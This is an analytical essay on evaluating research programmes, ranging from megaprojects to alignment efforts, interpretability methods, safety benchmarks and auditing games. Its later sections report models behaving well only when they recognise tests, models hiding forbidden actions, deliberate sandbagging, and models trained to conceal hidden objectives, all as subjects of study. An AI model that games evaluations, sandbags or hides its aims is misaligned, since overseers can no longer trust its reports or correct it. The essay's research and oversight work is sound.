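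The real cases are too few to establish rates like these. If half of all successful programmes began with an undefined goal, two successes picked at random would still both lack that sign a quarter of the time. To be fairly confident that fewer than one success in ten has it, a researcher would need about 29 successes, all without it. Nobody knows the overall failure rate for large research programmes either, and the 60% in the example is invented.

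### Overruns, and why the worst proposals can win

Researchers have much larger samples of railways, dams and other construction projects. Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford University has assembled what he describes as the largest database of their estimated and actual costs and benefits. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), he reports that nine out of ten megaprojects (ventures of all kinds that typically cost a billion dollars or more) went over budget. Rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average and attracted about half the expected passengers. The overruns did not shrink over the 70 years for which he has comparable figures.

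Overruns are therefore so common that they barely help to distinguish failures from successes. Suppose again that 60 of 100 projects fail and that 90 go over budget. Even if all 60 failures went over budget, a project with an overrun would have a 67% chance of failing (60 in 90), compared with 60% for projects overall.

Flyvbjerg also estimates that only about one megaproject in a thousand meets its targets for cost, time and benefits. He multiplies together a one-in-ten chance for each target, which is valid only if the three outcomes are independent. In his own data, late projects tend to cost more, so the true share is probably higher. His stronger evidence is that he and his colleagues could not find enough successes for a statistical study.

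Those three targets are also a poor test of research. ICOT reached its speed target on schedule, while LIGO cost about 40% more than its 1991 estimate. Anyone who judged the two by budget and timetable alone might have preferred ICOT.

Flyvbjerg's explanation for the bad forecasts applies more directly to research. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) summarises the two causes he gives. One is *optimism bias*, in which planners honestly expect things to go better than they will. The other is *strategic misrepresentation*, in which they deliberately give false figures to win money or approval. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in a newspaper column that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment".

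If applicants can exaggerate, a funder who picks the best-looking proposal may get the worst project, a problem Flyvbjerg calls "survival of the unfittest". Suppose two teams each offer benefits worth €150 million. The first team's project will cost €100 million, and the team forecasts this correctly. The second team's project will cost €200 million, but the team forecasts €75 million. By these forecasts, the second project returns €2 for every euro spent and the first returns €1.50, so the funder chooses the second and loses €50 million.

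The competition that the Human Brain Project won seems to have worked this way, although the applicants may have believed their own promises. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, suspect that planners often come to believe the forecasts that suit them. Whether applicants are sincere hardly matters to a funder, because the forecast is wrong either way.

Flyvbjerg also lists, as a typical fault of megaprojects, early overcommitment to one concept, which leaves nobody seriously studying the alternatives. That supports treating a single approach as a risk, even though it did not separate the failures from the successes among the seven programmes in the table. A single approach may be harmful only when the concept is unproven.

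### Do people keep funding their own mistakes?

Reviewers may also want a programme to continue because they chose it. Psychologists call it *escalation of commitment* when people stick with a decision even though its results keep getting worse. The best-known evidence is an experiment Barry Staw published in 1976, in which 240 University of Illinois students each played a financial officer at a company that had given $10 million to one of its two divisions. Some students had made that choice themselves, while others took over from the officer who had made it. After seeing how both divisions had performed over the next five years, each student divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students were especially committed to the earlier choice if they had made it themselves and it had turned out badly.

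*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online. The table shows how much of $20 million participants gave, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

| Results of the first investment | Participant had chosen it | Someone else had chosen it |
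|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.5m | $9.0m |
| Bad | $8.4m | $7.0m |

People favoured their own choices after good results as well as bad ones. When the division they had chosen did badly, they gave most of the new money to the other division. If people escalated mainly to justify their mistakes, the gap between the two columns would have been larger after bad results, but it was smaller. The replicators describe their results as partial support for Staw.

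Other attempts to replicate the effect have done no better. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. The *Knee-deep in the big muddy* entry in FORRT's replication database lists that failure and one mixed result, but does not yet include the 2025 study.

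There is more support for the related sunk cost effect, in which people continue a project because they have already spent a lot on it. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments and found that the effect was large, and stronger for information technology projects. But most escalation experiments ask people about imaginary money, according to *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*. Real reviewers may have salaries, friendships and reputations at stake.

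The experiments therefore give only modest support to the idea that someone other than the person who approved a grant should decide whether to renew it. The case against reviewers who benefit from a project's continuation does not depend on these experiments. The researchers who steered cancer virus contracts to one another had a financial motive, which explains what they did without a theory of self-justification.

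Stopping too soon is also an error, though funders who think only about escalation may forget it. NIF would have been an example if the government had closed it in 2012. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that wrongly stopping a project affects later decisions differently from wrongly continuing one, and the same may be true of funders.

### Lakatos's test: does the programme predict anything new?

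The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell whether a line of research is advancing. He thought that scientists protect a few central assumptions, which he called the *hard core*. When a prediction fails, they keep the hard core and change the less important assumptions around it. Good scientists do this too, so a failed prediction does not by itself show that a programme is in trouble. Lakatos's test was whether the change leads to anything new.

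Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, calls a series of theories *progressive* if each new version predicts an unexpected fact and some of these predictions prove correct. Otherwise the series is *degenerating*. In a 1973 radio talk, transcribed in LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience*, he cited Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict a comet's return as an example of progress. His example of degeneration was Marxism. Its followers had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised country, and they explained why it happened in Russia only after it had occurred.

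When a project misses a goal, a funder can check whether its explanation leads to a testable prediction. NIF's physicists blamed their failure in 2012 partly on uneven compression, which implied that a steadier implosion would release more energy. Experiments in 2013 confirmed this, making it less likely that the explanation was just an excuse. ITER's managers gave reasons for missing the 2016 schedule that may all be true, but those reasons do not lead to a similar test.

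The cancer virus programme is harder to classify, but its theory was partly progressive by Lakatos's standard. Huebner's changes to the theory look like repeated attempts to rescue it, but the last version included a surprising prediction, that healthy cells contain genes that can cause cancer, and the 1976 experiment confirmed that part. Lakatos's test applies only to theories, so a funder still has to ask whether the new facts bring the goal any closer.

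The Human Brain Project did badly on the test because, according to Frégnac and Laurent, its simulations had no biological hypotheses to test and so could not produce a surprising success or an informative failure.

Lakatos did not say how long to wait. He wrote that confirming a new prediction "may take an indefinite time", and in the radio talk he asked critics to be lenient with young programmes, which might need decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes the dilemma Paul Feyerabend saw in this. Funders who drop degenerating programmes will end some that would have recovered, but if they keep funding them, the test has no clear purpose. Lakatos replied that philosophers should judge the state of a programme and leave decisions about money to others, which does not help funders make those decisions.

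In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, applied the test to explanations of group differences in IQ scores. He judged that the environmental approach was degenerating compared with the hereditary one. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported that children and grandchildren were scoring far higher than earlier generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. A funder who had acted on Urbach's verdict would have dropped the approach that later evidence supported. The test seems more useful for questioning a team after a miss than as a rule for ending its funding. The team should be able to say what its explanation for the miss predicts that the old plan did not.

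### Hirschman's case for not knowing

The economist Albert Hirschman would have objected to looking for warning signs before a project starts. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), he argued that planners underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to solve them. Because they don't know how hard the project will be, they start work they would otherwise never begin, get stuck, and find solutions they could not have planned. Hirschman called this the Hiding Hand. On this view, a funder who insisted on realistic forecasts would turn down some of the best projects.

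Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested Hirschman's argument on infrastructure projects in 104 countries. They had figures for both costs and benefits for 327 of the projects. The argument requires unexpected benefits to outweigh unexpected costs, and this happened in only 22% of the projects. One was the Great Belt bridge in Denmark, which cost 45% more than forecast but was used 90% more. On average, costs were 53% above forecast and benefits were 11% below.

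Flyvbjerg and Sunstein also criticise how Hirschman chose his evidence. He studied 11 projects and admitted to a colleague that he emphasised the unexpected successes. They compare this to studying only successful entrepreneurs and concluding that optimism leads to success because most of them are optimists, when most entrepreneurs who failed may have been optimists too.

Other researchers defended Hirschman. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, objected that the test ignored unintended effects and most of each project's life. Ika found that the Hiding Hand prevailed in a sample of 161 projects funded by the World Bank. Lepenies (2018) thought that a large statistical sample was the wrong tool for judging an argument built on close observation. Flyvbjerg replied in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018) that Hirschman had called the pattern typical, which is a claim about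 how often it occurs, and that several projects Hirschman counted as successes had failed soon after he finished his study.

Flyvbjerg has the better evidence on infrastructure. Hirschman did claim that his pattern was typical, although in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* (2019) he wrote more cautiously that people stuck with unexpected difficulties "sometimes even succeed". Ika's complaint is stronger for research, because Flyvbjerg and Sunstein measured benefits by use in the first year. By that measure, the human genome sequence would have looked like a poor investment for medicine, and the work on retroviruses would have got no credit for its later use against HIV.

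LIGO's leaders were open about the first detectors' chances of success and still got the money, which is evidence that leaders don't have to hide a project's risks from funders. But LIGO is only one case, and there may be good projects nobody has heard of because their leaders were equally honest and didn't get funded.

Hirschman's argument is most persuasive for small, early projects. In a pre-paradigmatic field such as alignment, researchers often cannot define the goal or say which part will be hardest until they have worked on the problem for a while. An undefined goal is therefore acceptable when someone asks for a year's salary to explore an idea, but it is a warning sign when the same person asks for ten years of funding and promises a result by a given date.

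## Alignment programmes that missed or changed their goals

Alignment researchers have already abandoned or redirected several programmes. Two of the four described here had public target dates in 2027, and in each case the organisation changed course before then. The four programmes had far smaller budgets than the megaprojects, and most changed direction much sooner.

### MIRI's mathematics of agents

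The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, grew out of an institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. In 2014 it published an agenda, without a deadline, for research on *agent foundations*, the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. Its researchers argued that people who could not describe a trustworthy agent even in theory were unlikely to build one.

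The best-known result came in 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a theory called logical induction. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, but a real computer has to work out those consequences. Before it has calculated the trillionth digit of π, it should give each possible digit a probability of about one in ten. Garrabrant's team treated such probabilities as prices in a betting market. They devised an algorithm that sets prices so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The work advanced mathematics, but the algorithm is far too slow to use, and nobody has turned it into a way of making an AI system safer.

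In 2017 MIRI's leaders started new research that involved more programming. In part of it, researchers looked for a different foundation for AI that would be easier to understand than today's neural networks. The leaders announced in 2018 that they would keep the results private by default, because they feared helping others build dangerous systems. In December 2020 Malo Bourgon, who later became chief executive, wrote in MIRI's annual update that this research had made limited progress and that the leaders were looking for more promising paths.

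In its strategy update of January 2024, MIRI put policy first, public communication second and technical research third. Its leaders now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they wanted governments to stop the development of more capable systems. MIRI kept some technical staff to study how an international agreement could work. Its agent foundations researchers left during 2024.

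MIRI's 2020 admission that its work had been disappointing is believable because MIRI had little to gain from it. Outsiders had not seen the work, so they could not have forced MIRI's leaders to admit this. But the secrecy also means that outsiders can't check whether three years was a fair trial, or learn from what went wrong.

### Ten months of Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team aimed to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", while acknowledging that success was not guaranteed. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run many copies of it. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

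That promise was smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI was still buying computing power. If its total had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of the total after three years. OpenAI also did not say publicly how it would calculate the 20%, so outsiders could not check whether the team was receiving it.

In December 2023 the team published an experiment on how people might supervise a system more capable than themselves. The researchers used a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, to label examples, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. With some changes to the training, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the weak model. The researchers warned that the comparison was imperfect, because a future model might imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated the weak model's.

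Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Within days, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never given it close to 20%. OpenAI said that spreading the researchers across the company would help it achieve its safety goals.

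No research result prompted this decision, so the team's closure is very weak evidence about whether its plan would have worked. OpenAI kept the papers and some of the people but dropped the goal as a separate commitment. In late 2025, Arb Research found no named successor to the team and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue similar work.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

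In June 2024, after the team had disbanded, former members published a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) for GPT-4. SAEs were then the most popular tool in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model.

As a model reads each word or piece of a word, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. These were hard to interpret one neuron at a time because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons and so stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

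An SAE is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those patterns. It learns a large dictionary of them, called features, and must rebuild each activation from the dictionary. In the simplest version, its training also penalises it for the total amount of features it uses. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, and the dictionary contains "football" as (1, 0), "France" as (0, 1) and "cooking" as (0.7, 0.7). There are two obvious ways to rebuild the activation (2.1, 2.1):

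```
2.1 × football + 2.1 × France    total used: 4.2
3 × cooking                      total used: 3
```

The penalty favours the second. If the training works, each activation becomes a short list of features that a person can read.

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so researchers could not check whether an SAE had found the right ones. They relied on proxies, such as how accurately it rebuilt the model's activations, which could make an SAE look better than it was. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing the activations in one layer with an SAE's version usually made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. He thought many people had missed this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. OpenAI acknowledged the same problem with its GPT-4 SAE, which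 caused a loss equivalent to about a tenfold cut in computing power.

### Google DeepMind's test against a simpler method

In 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to study them in more depth. That summer it released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs. Making the collection took about 15% as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B, one of the models it covered.

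The team then asked whether SAEs could do anything useful that a simpler method could not. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already let researchers do something new. They chose the task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, whether or not the model agrees to help.

The rival method was a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. It learns the weights from labelled examples. The researchers thought a detector built from a few readable SAE features might work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer ways to fit accidental details in its training examples.

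The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and held back 3,850 of a different kind. Some harmful prompts contained *jailbreaks*, text meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules, and the final test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to repeat them in capital letters.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using the single best SAE feature could not learn the training examples. With about 20 features, it learned them and handled similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the SAE's reconstructed activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information the probe needed.

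SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these clues before the final comparison. Smith and colleagues note that removing them slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned the clues and failed on new prompts.

The team found its result disheartening but did not think it was enough to justify a change of direction. However, other groups were finding the same thing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 113 datasets, under conditions chosen to favour SAEs, such as having few labelled examples. SAEs sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, recounts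 that promising early results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough rival method, although they "really wanted SAEs to win". They also suspect that how accurately an SAE rebuilds activations is a poor guide to its usefulness.

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving lower priority to basic research on SAEs. They kept SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour but moved on to other work, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They also suggested that the field had put too much effort into SAEs. In December the team's leader, Neel Nanda, and his colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up the goal of reverse-engineering whole models and would work directly on practical safety problems.

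### Were the neurons readable all along?

SAEs may have addressed a problem that was less serious than it looked. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, which he helped produce. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, says researchers published only one example of a circuit that seemed to spread a concept across unrelated neurons, and that he never saw another.

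He now blames the design of the old image model for most of its unreadable neurons. When he retrained it with later design improvements, keeping the size and data the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He also found that neurons often pick up related meanings during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied.

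Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Both Cammarata and Hilton could be right, because researchers may be able to name every part of a model without knowing how the model works.

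More systematic evidence followed in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working with Anthropic, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

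*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire paper that Cammarata co-wrote, found that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised parts of one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many for each piece of text as the smallest, so explaining a single prediction could become harder as models grow, even if every neuron is readable.

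In Part 2 of the same work, Shone and Dunlap used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which had also outperformed SAEs. Neurons need no such training, though, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models. The new findings weaken the original reason for building SAEs, but researchers have not yet shown that going back to neurons will make models safer.

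### Anthropic shortens its horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team had the most ambitious goal of the four. It wanted to break a network into understandable parts, work out how they interact, and so explain the whole network's behaviour. In May 2024 it published a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main models. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

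*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted over the past year, and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and Anthropic needed help with current problems. Its models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for catching problems.

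An audit in 2025 had shown what the practical work could achieve. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to Nanda's team, the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Lindsey's group found the pattern of activity linked to that recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Without this work, Anthropic might have concluded from an unreliable test that it had solved the problem.

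The team has also had more success at translating activations into ordinary language than at explaining every mechanism. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, the same proxy that proved unreliable for SAEs, and does not directly reward true descriptions. But this time the researchers also tested the tool on a practical task, in which AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those without it. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

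Amodei's target is still open. It concerned detecting problems, which the team could do without fully explaining the network, so the new priorities may even help. The older aim of complete understanding is no longer the team's main focus. Lindsey said so openly, whereas the Human Brain Project's assessors judged that project by its data platform without saying that its original aim had been put aside.

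### How long the changes took and what they cost

| Programme | Time before the change | Who decided | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's private research | About 3 years | MIRI's leaders | Slow progress |
| MIRI's focus on technical research | About 10 years from the 2014 agenda | MIRI's leaders | Too little time left |
| Superalignment | 10 months of a planned 48 | OpenAI's management | Its leaders resigned |
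| DeepMind's SAE research | About 1 year after it became a main goal | The research team | Poor results against simpler methods |
| Anthropic's aim of full understanding | About 5 years | The research team | Urgent safety work and slow progress |

DeepMind's team was probably the quickest to respond to evidence because it picked a task on which SAEs could clearly lose. Its researchers also had other projects to move to, whereas a team that develops only one method may have to close if that method fails.

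The costs are hard to compare. MIRI was spending roughly $6 million to $7 million a year by 2020, and the companies do not publish what their teams cost. Even generous estimates would be a small fraction of the Human Brain Project's €607 million. The greater loss may have been researchers' time. Much of the interpretability field worked on SAEs for about two years before anyone rigorously compared them with simple alternatives on many tasks. Kantamneni and Engels found only a few earlier studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, each based on a single example, and surprisingly few negative results.

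### Healthy correction or whatever is easiest to measure?

An optimist can point out that most of these researchers changed direction voluntarily. DeepMind's team designed a test, found that its own method failed it, and published the result. Cammarata argued against evidence he had helped to find. In the Fifth Generation project, by contrast, the evaluators were still asking for a fair comparison after ten years. Researchers in a field without settled methods should expect many of their early ideas to fail, and they learn more when people report those failures quickly.

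A pessimist could see these changes as a move away from long-term research. MIRI's theory of ideal agents and Anthropic's full account of a network were attempts at deep understanding that could take many years, and both gave way to more immediate work. DeepMind chose its test partly because it could measure the outcome objectively. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer tools that help with the models they sell now. If every team moves to problems it can solve within 18 months, nobody may be ready for a system that can hide its aims from every current monitor.

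The SAE tests do not rule out this worry. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. Researchers have plenty of harmful prompts but few trustworthy examples of a capable model secretly working against its developers, and they may not know what other problems to look for. SAEs were supposed to help by listing a model's concepts without being told what to find. Losing to a probe on a task with good labels is therefore weaker evidence against using SAEs for this purpose. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which tasks suit SAEs best, but they fairly point out that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find a task where they outperform other methods.

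The optimist explains DeepMind's decision better, because the team stated what it expected and the results contradicted it. The pessimist's worry applies more to Anthropic, where urgent problems would have pulled researchers away from long-term work even if that work had been going well. Neither view explains Superalignment, which ended because of a conflict inside OpenAI.

Researchers can also abandon an approach too early. If Cammarata is right, the field gave up on individual neurons because of one badly designed image model, weak tools and a single misread circuit, then spent years building substitutes. He reopened the question using models that anyone can download, and he describes the work as taking many months. A funder could afford to keep a few people on a question for that long, even after the large teams have left it.

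## Progress indicators that alignment funders could use

A funder who keeps a few people working on an unfashionable question still has to find out whether they are making progress. No single indicator can show this, because alignment research includes training methods, tools for inspecting models, theories and proofs, and each indicator suits only some of this work. A grantee whose funding depends on one indicator will also usually find a way to game it.

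### Safety benchmarks and general capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI companies often cite safety benchmarks as evidence that a new model is safer than the last one. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether these scores measure anything apart from general ability. They collected 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into one capability score for each model. Then they compared the models' ranking by capability score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relation and −100% the reverse order. On every benchmark in the table, a higher score is supposed to mean a safer model.

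| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round a model's rules | −31% |
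| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking knowledge that would help to make weapons | −81% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four benchmarks correlate more strongly with capability than capability tests usually do with each other. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, so a company can train a larger model, score higher on one of these benchmarks and advertise the result as progress on safety. They call this safetywashing, and warn that researchers have a similar incentive to describe capability work as safety work in grant applications.

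The scoring formula can affect how closely a measure tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure of its answers. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy because part of its formula shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A measure without that part had a correlation of only 20.1%.

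A property can matter even if scores for it correlate highly with general capability, since people are better off with truthful models whatever made them truthful. Ren and colleagues argue that more capable models will probably have such properties anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. That is sensible as long as the trend continues, but a more capable model might score well only because it recognises the test. A low correlation proves little by itself, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

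Two of the earlier programmes relied on numbers that could improve without the programme succeeding. ICOT's inference speeds rose, but ordinary computers were getting faster too, and cancer survival rose partly because doctors were diagnosing patients earlier.

Funders have begun to ask for better progress indicators. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the Alignment Project's research agenda, requests realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems on which more capable models do no better than weaker ones, or do worse. It also requests a benchmark for the quality of research advice, with evidence that scores do not simply track general progress in AI. If larger models score no higher on a benchmark, a researcher who raises the score has probably done more than switch to a larger model. UK AISI knew of no earlier work on either request.

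### Subtracting what capability predicts

Until such benchmarks exist, a funder can take an existing one and subtract the part of each score that capability predicts. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable figures from four safety benchmarks for AI agents, run on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each is safe or unsafe. The model's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe records and the share of safe records that it judges correctly.

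Wang and colleagues adjust for capability by comparing ranks, but a straight line shows the idea more simply. The calculation below uses the 18 models in their main table and measures capability by GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The line that best fits those models gives each one a predicted balanced accuracy:

```
predicted score = 0.477 + 0.00436 × GPQA score

o3-mini:        0.477 + 0.00436 × 77.2 = 0.81   actual 0.76   difference −0.05
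Mixtral-8x22B:  0.477 + 0.00436 × 33.2 = 0.62   actual 0.70   difference +0.08
```

OpenAI's o3-mini scores higher than Mixtral-8x22B, but it falls below the score predicted for it, while Mixtral exceeds its prediction. The differences between actual and predicted scores are rough, because each model took the benchmark only once and GPQA measures knowledge of science rather than the ability to follow what an agent is doing. Subtracting the predicted score also removes any real safety that comes with capability. A company choosing a model should therefore look at the raw score, while a funder who wants to know what a research method added should look at the difference. Testing the same model with and without the method is better still, if a team can do it.

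The adjustment leaves something to measure, because models from different developers differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. After the adjustment, models that completed less of the harmful work in the AgentHarm benchmark also tended to resist jailbreaks better, with a correlation of 0.72. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation suggests that they measure the same thing, but it doesn't show that either measures safety in general.

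A badly chosen score can make a useless model look good. R-Judge's official score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that answered "unsafe" every time would catch all of them and be right in 52.7% of its alarms:

```
F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69
```

The program never reads a record, yet it beats five of the 21 models with valid results. AgentHarm has a different flaw in that it gives a model credit for safety when the model attempts a harmful task and fails. Llama-3.1-8B looked the safest of the 18 models, but it was also one of the weakest.

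Small samples can also mislead funders. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two kinds of safety across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

Benchmarks suit work that aims to change a known behaviour, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. They don't measure progress on problems for which nobody has written tasks, and a developer can raise a model's score by training it on similar tasks.

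### Auditing games

An *auditing game* tests how well people can find hidden flaws in AI models. The organisers train a flaw into a model, and a separate team tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can count how often auditors miss it, which nobody can do with a model whose flaws are unknown.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic's researchers built the best-known example. The researchers wrote documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. The researchers trained a model on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports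 that three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective in 2025.

Auditors had more trouble in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where some of the models underperformed on purpose. The organisers locked those models' full ability behind a password so they could prove the models were holding back. The auditors could not identify the underperforming models from their answers alone.

People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce and vary in skill. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the 2025 game instead. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers pooled the findings of many agents, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic warns that these rates may be unrepresentative because its researchers developed and tested the agents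 on the same game.

AuditBench, published in February 2026, gives auditors many more models to work on. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They combined two ways of training in each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

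| Tools the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a program that has the model continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Chat and records of conversations from an earlier auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and a method that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Two of these tools made the auditing agent perform worse. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, so the agent wasted time on false leads. Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit overall. A tool can therefore produce accurate clues in a demonstration without helping anyone reach the right answer. A funder would learn this only from a test of the whole investigation.

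A blind test of this kind could have helped the American cancer virus programme. Its managers could have sent laboratories coded tissue samples, some with an animal retrovirus added and some without. Any laboratory that reported viruses in the clean samples would have lost credibility before its claims misled other scientists.

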